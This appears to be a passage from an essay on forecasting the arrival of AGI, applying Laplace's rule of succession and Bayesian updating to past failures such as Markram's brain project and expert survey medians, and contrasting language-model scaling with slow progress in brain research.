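AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2019 it had gone 63 years without producing an AGI. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 10% chance (7/71) of success by the end of 2026 and about 40% by 2061. Researchers in the surveys gave a 50% chance by about 2060, so their expertise had moved their forecast only slightly from an estimate based on elapsed time alone.

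Failure is strong evidence against a view only if that view made success likely. Suppose someone in 2009 thought Markram's approach was equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that a sound approach had an 80% chance of producing a human brain by 2019. The failure to produce one would lower that person's probability that the approach was sound from 50% to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%.

By contrast, someone who held the median view in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Even if 2022 had passed without success, the chance by 2040 would fall only from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. Nearly everyone had expected no AGI by 2019, so its absence should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

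What a quiet period means also depends on what is missing. Sandberg noted that if brain emulation needs better hardware, people will get plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals will come first. But if it needs a new idea in neuroscience, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period in which most people thought the field was getting nowhere.

The weakest part of Laplace's rule is its assumption that every year is alike. OpenAI could make a language model a hundred times larger in little more than a year, and GPT-2's results had already shown scores rising with size. Brain researchers had no comparable way to speed up. They knew which measurements they needed, but many required instruments that they would have had to invent, even with much more money. In 2019, those differences were better evidence about the next seven years than the fact that none of the three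 aims had been met.
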